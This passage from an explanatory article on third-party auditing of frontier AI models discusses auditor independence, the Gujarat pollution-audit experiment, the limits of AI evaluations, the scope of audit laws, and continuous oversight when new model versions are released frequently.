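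Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that verification bodies working to government standards could keep the facts separate from political choices. As Scholl describes the plan, the government can withdraw the licence of a body that fails to uphold its standards, and competition drives the bodies to improve their tests. Scholl replies that the bodies will compete on speed and price instead. Assigning auditors at random would prevent companies from shopping around, but in his view it would also remove the competition meant to improve the tests. The Californian recommendations include considering whether officials should assign the auditors.

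Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that auditors become much more honest when the audited company no longer chooses or pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported levels just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

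The Gujarat researchers could catch a dishonest auditor because anyone with the right instrument could measure the smoke again, but auditors of AI models don't have an instrument that good.

### Tests without an agreed standard

NPR quotes Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research as saying it is very hard to make sure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that each step from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents, introduces more sources of variation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers want.

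An honest auditor with a poor test will unknowingly issue false certificates. Making the auditor more independent doesn't help, but testing by a second method might. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says that outside assessors can test a safety conclusion by a different method, or can add staff and expertise to the developer's own testing. Only testing by a different method is a check on the developer, so assessors should state on the certificate which kind of work they did.

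Regulators could also test the auditors, much as AuditBench tested its automated investigator. A state could give every applicant for IVO status a set of models, some with planted defects and some without, and publish how many defects each applicant found and how many false alarms it raised. Buyers would then know roughly how much to trust a clean report from each auditor, at least for defects like the planted ones.

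The scope the law sets for an audit matters as much as the quality of the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of automated hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers could largely decide whether the law applied to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they examined.

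### When the next version arrives

A yearly audit works for a boiler because a boiler changes only by wearing out. If a developer releases a new version of a model every two months, an audit of one version is out of date for most of the year. An audit of the company's procedures stays current longer, because the procedures change more slowly, but it provides less evidence about any one model.

Continuous oversight is the main alternative. Mondaq reports that the California governor's order asked experts to consider placing verification bodies inside frontier companies. On-site inspectors could examine a new version before its release and see the design decisions that the York group wants safety cases to cover. They could also grow too close to the people they inspect. To prevent this, the US nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at every commercial power reactor site, moves them after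 at most seven years.

Lee and colleagues want to connect safety cases to live measurements, so that a claim loses its support as soon as the figures behind it change. They also propose a registry where regulators could trace how a case changed between versions. In the hospital example, a new version of the model would immediately invalidate the 1,000 checked drafts as evidence, and regulators would see in the registry that the top claim no longer had support.

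A doctor would then have to check another 1,000 drafts. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of work. With a new version every two months, the doctor would spend half the year on it. A hospital could manage this once a year if its supplier agreed to keep each certified version available for that long.
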